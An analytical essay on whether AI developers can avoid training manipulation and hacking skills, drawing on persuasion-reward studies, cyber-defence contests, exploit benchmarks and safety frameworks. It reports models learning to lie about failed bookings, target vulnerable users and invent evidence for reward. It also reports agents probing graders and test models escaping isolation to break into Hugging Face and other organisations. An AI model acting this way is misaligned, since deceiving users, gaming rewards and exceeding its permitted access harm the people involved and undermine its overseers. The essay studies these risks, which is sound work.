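The advantage also shrinks each time someone publishes a relevant dataset. If no one has yet measured a dangerous trait on a large scale, the most important decision may come before any AI company is involved, when a laboratory and its funder choose whether to collect the data and who may see them.

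## Can a developer avoid rewarding manipulation?

Pathogen data are scarce, but companies that sell products or run chatbots constantly collect data on what persuades people, including purchases, thumbs-ups and time spent in conversation. That makes manipulation the hardest of the three hazardous skills to define as a training task. A developer that wants to avoid training a model to hack can look for environments in which the model breaks into computer systems, but a model can learn to manipulate without an environment built for that purpose. If a company rewards a model for approval, time spent, sales, votes or changed opinions, and manipulation raises that metric, the reward trains the model to manipulate.

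### Why a changed mind is a poor measure of a good argument

Persuading people with good reasons means giving them accurate, relevant considerations that they can weigh for themselves. Manipulation changes what they believe or do in some other way, such as deceiving them, playing on a fear or making them dependent. The difference lies in how the change came about, and a verifier of opinion change measures only how large it was. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, write the size of the change as

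J = μ_T − μ_0

where μ_0 is how strongly the listener believes the model's claim at the start, and μ_T how strongly after T rounds of conversation. (Wei also led the earlier study of low-budget hacking agents.) If sound evidence moves a listener from 10% to 60%, the model earns 0.5. If an invented witness moves the listener equally far, it also earns 0.5, and training reinforces both conversations equally. If the invented witness gets the listener to 70%, training favours the lie. Measuring again a month later wouldn't solve this, since people can hold false beliefs for a long time.

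Sorting persuasion methods by hand is also difficult. Wei and colleagues use a list of 42 persuasion strategies and class 11 as misaligned, including false information, threats and creating dependency. They class anchoring, which means setting a reference point that pulls later judgements towards it, as acceptable. But anchoring with an inflated "original price" can lead shoppers to pay too much, and those shoppers might class it as misaligned.

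### What models learned from approval, sales and votes

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

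In another setting, users told the model about a temptation such as drug use, and some rewarded it for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background. It encouraged those users and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average satisfaction score would have hidden the problem. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often showed no deterioration.

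The researchers had written the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such users but not how common they are. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used audiences that nobody had designed to favour deception. A language model played 20 characters, who chose between pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts about a news story. El and Zou then trained two small models to imitate the winning messages. In the version shown here, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A separate model checked the messages for problems.

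| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

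The models behaved worse after training in nine of the table's ten comparisons, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The exception was Llama on social media, which produced less disinformation while its posts became slightly more popular. Rewarding engagement therefore doesn't increase falsehood in every model.

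The paper's headline figures make the effects sound larger than they are. The "188.6% more disinformation" is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, and the accompanying "7.5% engagement boost" means the trained model won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version. For sales, the abstract pairs the gain from one training method with the rise in misrepresentation from another. Counting populist rhetoric as a harm is also a political judgement that many candidates would dispute. Still, the direction of the effects is fairly consistent, and a rise of three percentage points would mean about 30,000 more false posts in every million.

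El and Zou also tested whether the gains carried over to people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred them 55.9% of the time, so for this task at least, they were a very good substitute for real people.

### Do falsehoods make a model more persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on real people. In it, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a statement before and after discussing political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

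To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. In new conversations, the model talking to the participant drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the predictor picked one. This selects for opinion change without altering the talking model's parameters, so it isn't reinforcement learning. On two open-weight Llama models, the method increased opinion change by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The smaller Llama's effect on opinion rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the method added only 0.6 points on average.

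Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This had no clear effect on persuasion, and it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points. So training on political argument doesn't have to make a model less accurate. The loss of accuracy in the other condition came from selecting replies for their predicted persuasive effect.

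A much larger change came from OpenAI's own updates. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI rewarded in between, so the change could have come from rewarding user approval, from some other reward or from general training. A developer may make its models more persuasive without intending to.

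The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by packing conversations with factual claims, and the most persuasive models made more errors when told to do this. But the errors don't seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. This is encouraging because it suggests a developer could penalise falsehoods without making its model much less persuasive.

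Wei and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern when they trained models with GRPO, using 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court. A small Qwen model acted as prosecutor and a larger one as juror. The prosecutor had three rounds to argue for conviction, using only a fixed list of evidence. Its reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

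After 100 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor could shift a sceptical juror's belief by 86 percentage points, up from 49. It also invented more than six pieces of evidence per trial, up from about one. Inventing evidence carried over to tasks it hadn't trained on, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. Fabrication, misrepresentation and pressuring the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger changes in belief, though logical argument was also associated with them.

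At least two explanations could reconcile this with the study of British adults. Invented evidence may matter more in a trial, where the juror has no prior opinion of the case, than in a conversation about familiar policies. Or models may be easier to fool than people. If so, training a model on simulated listeners would teach it to lie more than training it on real people would, even though lying would help it little with real people.

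### What a developer could decline to reward

The strictest form of abstention is to keep outcomes such as sales and thumbs-ups out of training. A company could still count them to run the business, but not use them as rewards or to choose which conversations a model imitates. The rule would also have to cover choosing replies during a conversation, since Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive that way without training them. Using approval ratings to decide which version of a model to release also selects for approval, though more weakly.

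A developer can hardly avoid rewarding approval entirely, because post-training commonly rewards the answers that people prefer. But the developer can often reward something closer to what the user needs. In the booking example, a verifier could check whether the ticket exists instead of whether the user is pleased, and the model would then get no reward for lying about the booking. The developer can't make this replacement when the task itself is to sell something or win a vote.

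Developers would also have to look for persuasion in environments built for other purposes, much as Moonshot found security tasks among its general ones. Tasks such as negotiating a price or running a simulated company reward profit, and a model can raise profit by deceiving the other side. Wei and colleagues cite a business simulation by the company Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get better prices from suppliers.

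A second option is to keep the persuasion reward and add an honesty check. The model still practises persuading, so this isn't abstention, but it may be the more realistic choice for a company that sells a negotiating assistant. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic that a judge model detected in a conversation. A tactic then increased the total reward only if it moved the juror by more than 30 percentage points.

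With this penalty, the number of misaligned tactics per trial fell by 57% for the smaller prosecutor and 55% for the larger. Persuasion rose by only 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% after training without the penalty and with a simpler prompt. The best results came from first training the models on honest arguments written by a stronger model, then applying the penalty. This reduced misaligned tactics by 72% and 61% and raised persuasion by 31% and 49%.

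Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, and falsehoods proved harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty counts each kind of tactic only once, so a prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without further penalty. The same model served as both juror and judge, so some of the improvement could come from tactics that this judge doesn't recognise.

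Simpler remedies were less effective. Instructions and honest examples helped at first, but their effect faded once training rewarded only the change in belief. The researchers also trained the prosecutors to recognise fabricated evidence. The prosecutors learned to do this almost perfectly, but kept using about as many misaligned tactics as before.

The third option is to build persuasion measures only for testing. A company needs one to find out whether its ordinary training is making a model more manipulative. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of two GPT-4o versions is a good example of what such a measure could reveal. As with hacking tests, this counts as abstention only as long as the company keeps the measure out of training.

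### If these rewards are so cheap, will anyone hold back?

The main practical objection is that companies have strong reasons to use these rewards and almost nothing to stop them. Williams and colleagues point out that user ratings cost the developer nothing, and that optimising for satisfaction or engagement suits its commercial interests. El and Zou add that the public usually suffers the harm from deceptive messages, unless a court holds the company liable.

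A model can practice persuasion on a simulated audience, without waiting for real customers. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a simulated listener whose belief the training program can read after every turn by running the listener model once.

As this objection shows, abstention will be unpopular and may have little effect on the industry as a whole, but a single company can still abstain. Somebody has to decide what goes into a reward, and the company can write that decision down, have someone inside or outside the firm check it, and change it. An abstention rule is in one respect easier to follow than a rule against hacking practice, because the company only has to list the outcomes it won't optimise and doesn't have to decide which arguments are manipulative. However, the company also gives up training that would have made its models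 better at honest persuasion, such as encouraging people to take their medicine.

### How safety frameworks treat manipulation

The large developers' safety frameworks mostly assess what a finished model can do rather than what its training rewards. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and use. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a capability that calls for additional safeguards once a model reaches a critical level. Neither approach is a promise not to train on approval, engagement or sales.

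Anthropic has two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. It reaches the second if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. The second threshold also requires the model to win people's trust and exploit it, and to change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

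Anthropic tests for this in simulated social media networks, which ban accounts and limit activity as real platforms do. The model must run a campaign lasting several weeks, either to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting or to inflame social divisions. Anthropic uses versions of its models with reduced safety training, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. The table gives the median score, out of 32, for eight attempts at the hardest level.

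| Model (with reduced safety training) | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

In July, Anthropic judged that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction in a real campaign. Less than six weeks later, Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the second threshold. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the score was near the test's maximum and Claude simulated the targets. The fully trained versions refused to take part.

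These scores measure how well a model carries out a campaign, which takes persuasive writing and much the same general skills as AISI's simulated network attacks. Declining to reward persuasion would therefore probably do little to limit a model's ability to organise an influence operation. It is more likely to affect how the model treats the person it is talking to.

Anthropic is now developing a more realistic test. Such a test could settle whether a model has reached the second threshold only if it measured whether real people come to trust the model and keep the beliefs it gave them. A test that measured this would also be a more effective reward for training manipulation than anything in these experiments, so keeping it out of training would matter more.

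## Can defence and safety testing do without the same environments?

A company can keep a manipulation test out of training without taking away a skill that many people need for honest work. Leaving out hacking is harder, because the people who protect computer systems do much of what intruders do. They look for flaws, prove that the flaws are real and try to bypass their own fixes. Safety testers also need realistic hacking tasks to learn how dangerous a model is. How much declining to build hacking environments and checkers hinders these two groups depends on which automatic checkers are needed for both their work and attacks.

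### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose a photo viewer sets aside memory for a 100-character caption but never checks the caption's length. A longer caption overwrites whatever the program has stored next to that memory. A defender has to find this flaw, prove it is real, repair it and test the repair.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had competing teams automate this whole sequence in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and software from seven finalist teams worked on them for about 143 hours without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the contest's rules, code and results. Each step needs its own check:

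| Step | What the verifier checks | Who uses the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Whether a report matches a flaw that the organisers planted | Attackers and defenders |
| Proving | Whether a particular input crashes the flawed program | Attackers and defenders |
| Patching | Whether the repaired program survives that input and passes its ordinary tests | Defenders |
| Retesting | Whether it also survives inputs that played no part in the repair | Defenders, and attackers looking for a way round the repair |
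| Exploit development | Whether an input gives its sender control of the program | Attackers, and defenders deciding what to fix first |

Outside a contest, nobody has a list of the flaws, so a proof is usually the only automatic check on a claimed discovery.

The checks for proving and patching are nearly the same. Let c(x, P) be 1 if input x crashes program P and 0 otherwise, and let t(P) be 1 if P passes its ordinary tests. If P′ is the repaired version of P, the two rewards are

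proof: c(x, P)

repair: (1 − c(x, P′)) · t(P′)

A developer with a patching environment already has the flawed programs, the crashing inputs and the crash detector. To train a model in vulnerability discovery instead, the developer only has to reward the crash. Exploit development needs a further check that patching doesn't, because an engineer can add the missing length check to the photo viewer without knowing what an intruder could do with the overwritten memory.

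DARPA's scoring followed this division, with up to two points for a proof, up to six for a patch, and none for a working attack. In the agency's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, teams also built exploits against one another.

### What defenders achieved without exploits

A great deal of defensive work evidently needs no exploit verifier. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, at about $152 per task. They also found real flaws. DARPA first counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. Finalists kept searching for bonus prizes and had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

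The contest is weaker evidence about training. Most teams relied on commercial language models with carefully designed instructions and tools, and only one deployed a model it had fine-tuned. The results therefore don't show how much training on patching would help, or whether training on exploits would have made the systems better at defence.

Defenders seem to need proofs, meaning inputs that trigger a flaw, more than they need exploits. Three teams tried patching without a proof, and Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* attributes 3 of the 11 patches DARPA counted for real flaws to this approach. But four flaws in one document-handling program went unpatched because no team had triggered them. Not training models to find proofs would also achieve little, because an ordinary fuzzer, a program that tries huge numbers of varied inputs, found proofs for 34 of the 63 planted flaws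 without a language model.

The automatic checks for patches were unreliable. Zhang and colleagues gave two fairly simple AI agents the crashing inputs and had human reviewers read the patches that passed every check. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, for example by cutting off an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds. Another patch gave images the wrong colours at their edges, which no test covered. If a developer used these checks as a training reward, roughly four in ten of the patches that training reinforced would be wrong.

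Checking a patch more reliably requires trying harder to break it. The more accurate teams tended to test against several crashing inputs, run a fuzzer on the repaired program or have a model criticise the patch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests could let the systems attack each other's patches. That would add an attacker to a defensive environment, but the attacker could be rewarded for crashing the program without having to take control of it.

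### The argument for teaching agents to hack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) reject abstention almost entirely in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argue first that skilled hackers are scarce, so attackers have either concentrated on a few valuable targets or used generic tools against many. An AI agent can tailor an attack to each of thousands of small targets, and the attacker can profit even if most of the attacks fail. If an attempt costs c and a success brings in V, attacking pays whenever the success rate exceeds c/V. With made-up values of $5 and $10,000, one success in 2,000 attempts breaks even.

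They then argue that data filtering, refusal training, output filters and access controls all fail against someone who can run and retrain an open-weight model. They conclude that attacks by AI agents are inevitable, and that defenders need their own AI attackers to predict which flaws criminals will use.

Zhuo and colleagues want tests for every stage of an attack, and agents trained in cyber ranges, which replicate real networks for practice. To limit the danger, developers would assign each model to a release tier by its measured skill and confine offensive agents to isolated, audited ranges. Those agents' discoveries would help train defence-only agents that developers could release.

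There is good evidence that attackers will get some of the skill anyway. Opus 5 improved enormously without deliberate cyber training, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, still solved 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks. It is less clear that attackers will get whatever extra skill dedicated environments provide. Zhuo and colleagues themselves call trained hacking agents "underexplored" and write that good attack data is scarce, that labelling it takes experts and that current agents handle security tools poorly. If those obstacles are serious and a well-funded laboratory overcomes them, a leak of its models or environments could give criminals the extra skill sooner.

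The break-even formula supports their argument. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts is already well past the break-even rate of one in 2,000, so keeping it from reaching one in 20 wouldn't make crime unprofitable. It would still mean a fifth as many victims for the same number of attempts.

Defenders can use exploit skill to decide which flaws to fix first. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes a case in which Mythos Preview carried out an attack that two specialists, one of them Lee, had considered and dismissed as too complex to work reliably. People relying on the specialists' judgement would have underrated the flaw it exploited. This is a good reason for somebody to have a model with exploit skill, but not every developer needs to train one, because a few vetted organisations could rank flaws for everyone else.

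Zhuo and colleagues also answer the objection that criminals may avoid unreliable tools, arguing that imperfect tools such as phishing kits spread once they cut costs. To the objection that AI progress may stall, they reply that planning for a stall is risky, and progress has clearly continued since their paper appeared in February.

### Training defenders separately

The opposing approach is to build environments for patching, secure coding and detection, but leave out the verifier for exploits. DARPA's contest provides a template for patching. For secure coding, a model could write a new function, and the verifier could run ordinary tests and then inputs known to break carelessly written versions. In both cases, the model works on a program that doesn't adapt to counter it.

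Training an AI agent to defend a live network requires a simulated attacker. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026) summarises the advice of 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. In the usual design, a defending agent watches a simulated network and chooses actions such as scanning a machine, blocking traffic or restoring a machine to a clean state. A typical scoring rule deducts 2 points when an intruder compromises a machine and 1 point for restoring one, and adds 0.1 for leaving the network alone. The environment contains everything except the defender, including simulated users and the attacker. Without realistic users, the agent may learn to protect the network by disrupting everyone's work. If the attacker is too simple or predictable, the agent learns a defence that will probably fail on a real network.

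Most of these environments use attackers that follow fixed scripts. Developers can inspect the scripts, and the attackers don't become more skilful as the defender trains. But scripts will become less realistic as real intruders use adaptive AI agents, so developers may be tempted to train an attacker alongside the defender. They would then have built a hacking environment, even if they planned to release only the defender. It is uncertain how soon scripts will become inadequate, because Hicks and colleagues report expert opinion and don't compare defenders trained against different attackers.

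Patching and secure coding can therefore be separated well from exploit development, but network defence can be separated from offence only as long as scripted attackers are adequate. Vulnerability discovery can't be separated at all, because attackers and defenders use the same skill.

Anthropic has tried another way to give defenders the benefits of an offensive model, which is to build the model but restrict access to it. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that direct access is riskiest, because a malicious user can try to steer the model, and that the risk is much lower if users receive only specific outputs, such as a patch or a security alert.

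### Source code and compiled programs

Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 separate defence from attack by what the user gives the model. They allow searches for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Source code is the readable text that programmers write, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. An intruder studying a commercial product often has only the binary.

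Anthropic had reason to loosen its rules. It explains that a filter with a wider safety margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, and that Fable 5 had a wider margin than earlier models. Anthropic expected about 85% fewer interventions with Opus 5, according to SecurityWeek. The only change it lists from Fable 5's safeguards is the permission to search source code, so a large share of the blocked requests had probably been ordinary code review.

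The rule is easy to apply because a filter can detect the file type, but the file type is weak evidence of the user's intentions. Attackers can download open-source code as easily as its maintainers can, and defenders often have only a binary, such as when a hospital checks software it has bought. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes a later version of the rules, under which anyone may use the models to review code, patch known flaws, search their own source code and sort security alerts. Malware analysis and exploit validation may trigger the filters, and professionals who do such work have to apply for vetted access.

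A developer shouldn't decide which environments to build by whether they include source code. ExploitBench supplies the full source code of a browser engine and scores attacks on it, so a rule that allowed all source-code environments would allow exploit training. A better guide is what the verifier rewards. An environment teaches vulnerability discovery if the verifier rewards causing a crash, patching if it rewards preventing one, and exploit development if it rewards taking control of the program.

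Filters can also block defenders in an emergency. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions with leading commercial models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advised other defenders to have such a model ready, but added that the episode was not an argument against safety measures.

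Abstention would not have caused this problem, since a model never trained to hack can still read a log if no filter blocks it. The investigation may not have needed much exploit skill. GLM-5.1, the previous version of the model used, never got past the browser engine's internal protections on ExploitBench, though GLM-5.2 may be better. Filters do have the advantage that a provider can lift them. OpenAI gave Hugging Face trusted access to its models after the break-in, but a developer can't quickly supply a skill that none of its models has.

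### How a test becomes a training environment

Testers face a different problem, because any good automatic test of hacking comes with a verifier. ExploitBench shows how little separates the two uses. Each of its 41 tasks contains a flawed version of Chrome's V8 engine, tools for studying it and a grader that the model can call as often as it likes. The test's 16 achievements, which its designers call flags, fall into five tiers:

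| Tier | Flags | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flawed code | 2 | Records which parts of the program ran |
| Triggering the flaw | 3 | Compares the flawed version with a repaired one |
| Limited access to memory | 4 | Sets challenges with random values |
| Wider access to memory | 5 | Sets challenges with random values |
| Control of the program | 2 | Checks for an outcome that differs each time |

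For the upper three tiers, an attack must succeed in three rounds with fresh random values, which makes cheating difficult. In 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address and failed because the values changed. In 21 other cases, agents tried to inspect the grader, gain extra privileges or write to forbidden locations, but none of these attempts earned credit. This resistance to reward hacking is even more valuable in training than in testing.

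The graded flags also help when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose that none of 16 attempts achieves a full exploit, but 12 earn five flags and 4 earn seven. A pass-or-fail verifier gives all of them zero, so the model learns nothing from them under standard GRPO. With a point per flag, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The better attempts then have an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training favours the attempts that got further. These flags mark real progress towards an attack, unlike the partial credit in the cipher study, which misled the model by rewarding tidy formatting.

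Lee and Brumley say that the same set-up can be used for both training and testing, and they didn't reserve any of the flaws for just one of these uses. They published the code and the tasks. Brumley's company, Bugcrowd, also builds reinforcement learning environments for AI developers.

A developer would still need more than 41 tasks, or its model might learn the peculiarities of those flaws. Lee and Brumley have a script that prepares a new task from the identifier of a known flaw. Computing costs are a bigger obstacle, but a large developer could easily afford them. An attempt with Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, so 8,000 attempts, as in the cipher experiment, would cost about $1.6 million.

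### Keeping tests out of training

There are several ways to stop a test from becoming training material:

| Arrangement | Who can't train on the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Outsiders | The owner still can |
| Government-held range | Any developer | Testing depends on the government's time and access |
| Rule against training on tests | Developers that keep the rule | Outsiders can't easily check, and near-copies may escape it |

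Keeping a test set private protects the test's accuracy better than it enforces abstention. A government-held range such as AISI's separates testing from training, because the developer supplies a model and gets back a result. But this arrangement produces less evidence. AISI's published results rest on about ten attempts per network, and a developer that wants to check each new version of a model every week will need its own tests.

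A rule against training on tests has almost no drawbacks and lets developers keep those internal tests. The rule has to cover similar tasks as well as the tests themselves, since a developer could otherwise generate close substitutes with a script like Lee and Brumley's. It also has to cover transcripts of test runs, which a developer could train another model to imitate. Lee and Brumley have published all their transcripts from publicly available models online.

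The strongest arrangement for a developer that intends to abstain is probably to leave the most realistic exploit tests to a government or another outside body, and to adopt a broad rule against training on the tests it keeps. An auditor could check compliance by comparing the list of training environments with the list of tests.

### Estimating the worst case without training

A developer can measure a model's existing skill without training it on hacking. Testers usually turn off the filters first, as *ExploitGym* did in its main experiments.

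A model's score without further training depends heavily on the set-up. When Lee and Brumley sent automatic reminders to models that were stuck or had stopped early, GPT-5.5 gained limited access to memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to 8. With OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5 completed a full exploit, which it had not managed in the standard set-up. A single such score is therefore only a lower bound on what a skilled user could achieve.

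If a company hosts the model and doesn't let customers train it, testing the model with several good set-ups should give a fair estimate of the worst case. But anyone can give an open-weight model the practice that its developer withheld. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on hacking tasks to estimate that risk. A developer that refuses to do this can't directly measure how much the practice would help, so it has to infer the gain from similar models or let someone else run the experiment. A reasonable exception would be to have a government laboratory train a copy that nobody will release and delete it afterwards, so that the released model would still have had no such practice.

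### Tests that reached real systems

Building hazardous environments only for testing is also risky. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, OpenAI (2026) revealed that a group of its own models had been responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with reduced refusals, had been taking the ExploitGym test in what OpenAI called a highly isolated environment. They escaped, entered Hugging Face's systems and took solutions to the test. OpenAI's preliminary view was that they were trying to solve the test by any means. METR, which investigated later, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

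The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In one case, 15 outside computers ran malicious software that the model had published. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's environment had left them connected. Anthropic initially considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

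Anthropic partly changed its view after a longer investigation, which also found a fourth incident. It now thinks the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also mentions a separate incident during AISI's testing of Mythos 5, so incidents can happen in government testing too.

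These incidents count against the plan to confine offensive agents to audited ranges, though they don't rule it out. The Anthropic cases would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. OpenAI's case is more worrying because its models defeated the isolation, and developers can rely less on isolation as models get better at hacking.

Training would increase the exposure because it takes many more attempts than testing. At a rate of six runs in 141,006, a million training attempts would include about 43 such runs, although the number would depend mostly on how well the developer had sealed the environments. Anthropic says it has since hardened its training and testing environments, and that outside partners must now meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

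## Does abstention help if others build and publish environments?

A developer that doesn't train its own models in hacking environments cannot stop others from doing so. Researchers publish such environments, and at least one company sells them. The effect of abstention therefore depends on how good the available environments are and how long other developers would need to teach their models to hack with them.

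### What is already available

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, converted 658 public capture-the-flag exercises from a teaching archive at Arizona State University into tasks that a model can attempt. An expert can take an hour to set one up by hand, so the whole set might take 16 working weeks. A language model prepared each one in half a second on average, and all of them in less than six minutes.

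Two existing models then attempted the exercises, and the researchers trained smaller models to imitate 486 of the successful attempts. The same team's other project, *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), doesn't require running the exercises. It collected 6,188 write-ups, in which contestants explain how they solved a puzzle, and used language models to simulate the original contests, producing 9,464 training examples. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

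| Level of test | Tasks | Before training | After CTF-Dojo (486 examples) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| University | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

Both methods added more than 30 solved tasks, about half of them at high-school level. The number of professional-level tasks solved rose from two to seven. These are useful gains for a small model, but a leading developer would learn little from them, since the strongest models have essentially solved the professional-level tasks.

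CTF-Dojo achieved almost the same improvement with about a twentieth of the examples, which suggests that attempts in a working environment are more useful for training than simulated ones. Cyber-Zero also relied on a kind of verifier, since the researchers kept a simulated attempt only if it ended with the flag recorded in the published write-up. Neither project used reinforcement learning, which Zhuo and colleagues call a natural next step for CTF-Dojo.

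The commercial supply appears to be much larger. In May 2026 Bugcrowd announced a product with "hundreds of thousands" of environments made from real flaws in open-source software. Models practise finding, exploiting and patching the flaws, and a program scores every step. Bugcrowd says leading developers of language models already use the product, but it doesn't name them or report how much any model improved. Bugcrowd's *Cybersecurity RL environments for frontier AI*, a sales page, gives a lower figure, over 100,000, which would still be about 150 times as many environments as CTF-Dojo has.

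### Why a release is hard to take back

Anyone who has downloaded an environment can keep it, copy it and change it after its publisher withdraws it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes the same point about published models. Withdrawal also doesn't remove the skill from models already trained in the environment, because the skill is in their parameters.

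Coding agents make withdrawal even less effective because they make it easier to rebuild what was removed. CTF-Dojo prepared its tasks with DeepSeek-V3, a model from early 2025 that is far weaker than current ones. As long as the original exercises remain public, somebody with a better agent could probably recreate the collection with little effort. The virus data that Evo 2's developers left out also remained public, so others could probably collect it with little effort.

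Bugcrowd quotes an unnamed customer, the head of machine-learning infrastructure at a frontier laboratory, who said that building even a few hundred environments would have occupied the whole team for years. Bugcrowd sells environments, so it has a commercial reason to publish this claim. But building an environment around a flaw in real software does take more work than preparing a capture-the-flag exercise, which comes with its files and a hidden flag and can be prepared in half a second. For a real flaw, an engineer has to reconstruct the right old version of the program, make the flaw appear reliably and write a verifier that a model can't cheat. Lee and Brumley's script for ExploitBench already automates some of this work, so the need for engineering skill may be the obstacle that shrinks fastest.

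Realistic targets will probably stay scarce for longer. Bugcrowd uses only open-source software, while most organisations also run private software, configured in ways that outsiders can't see. They also have staff who may notice an intruder, whereas AISI's simulated networks still have no active defenders.

Reliable verifiers are also scarce. CTF-Dojo found four faulty exercises in a well-maintained teaching archive, even though comparing flags is about the simplest kind of check.

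The cost of computing power is an obstacle mainly for small groups. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made the least progress. At those prices, 8,000 attempts would cost roughly $680,000, $370,000 and $9,500 respectively, not including the cost of updating the model.

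### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can use distillation without building its own environment, because a stronger model supplies the worked examples. CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero both used distillation. DeepSeek-V3, which produced all of Cyber-Zero's examples and some of CTF-Dojo's, scored 30.3% on the same 323 tasks, and the much smaller Qwen model scored slightly higher after training. The researchers avoided OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because those companies restrict the use of their outputs for training.

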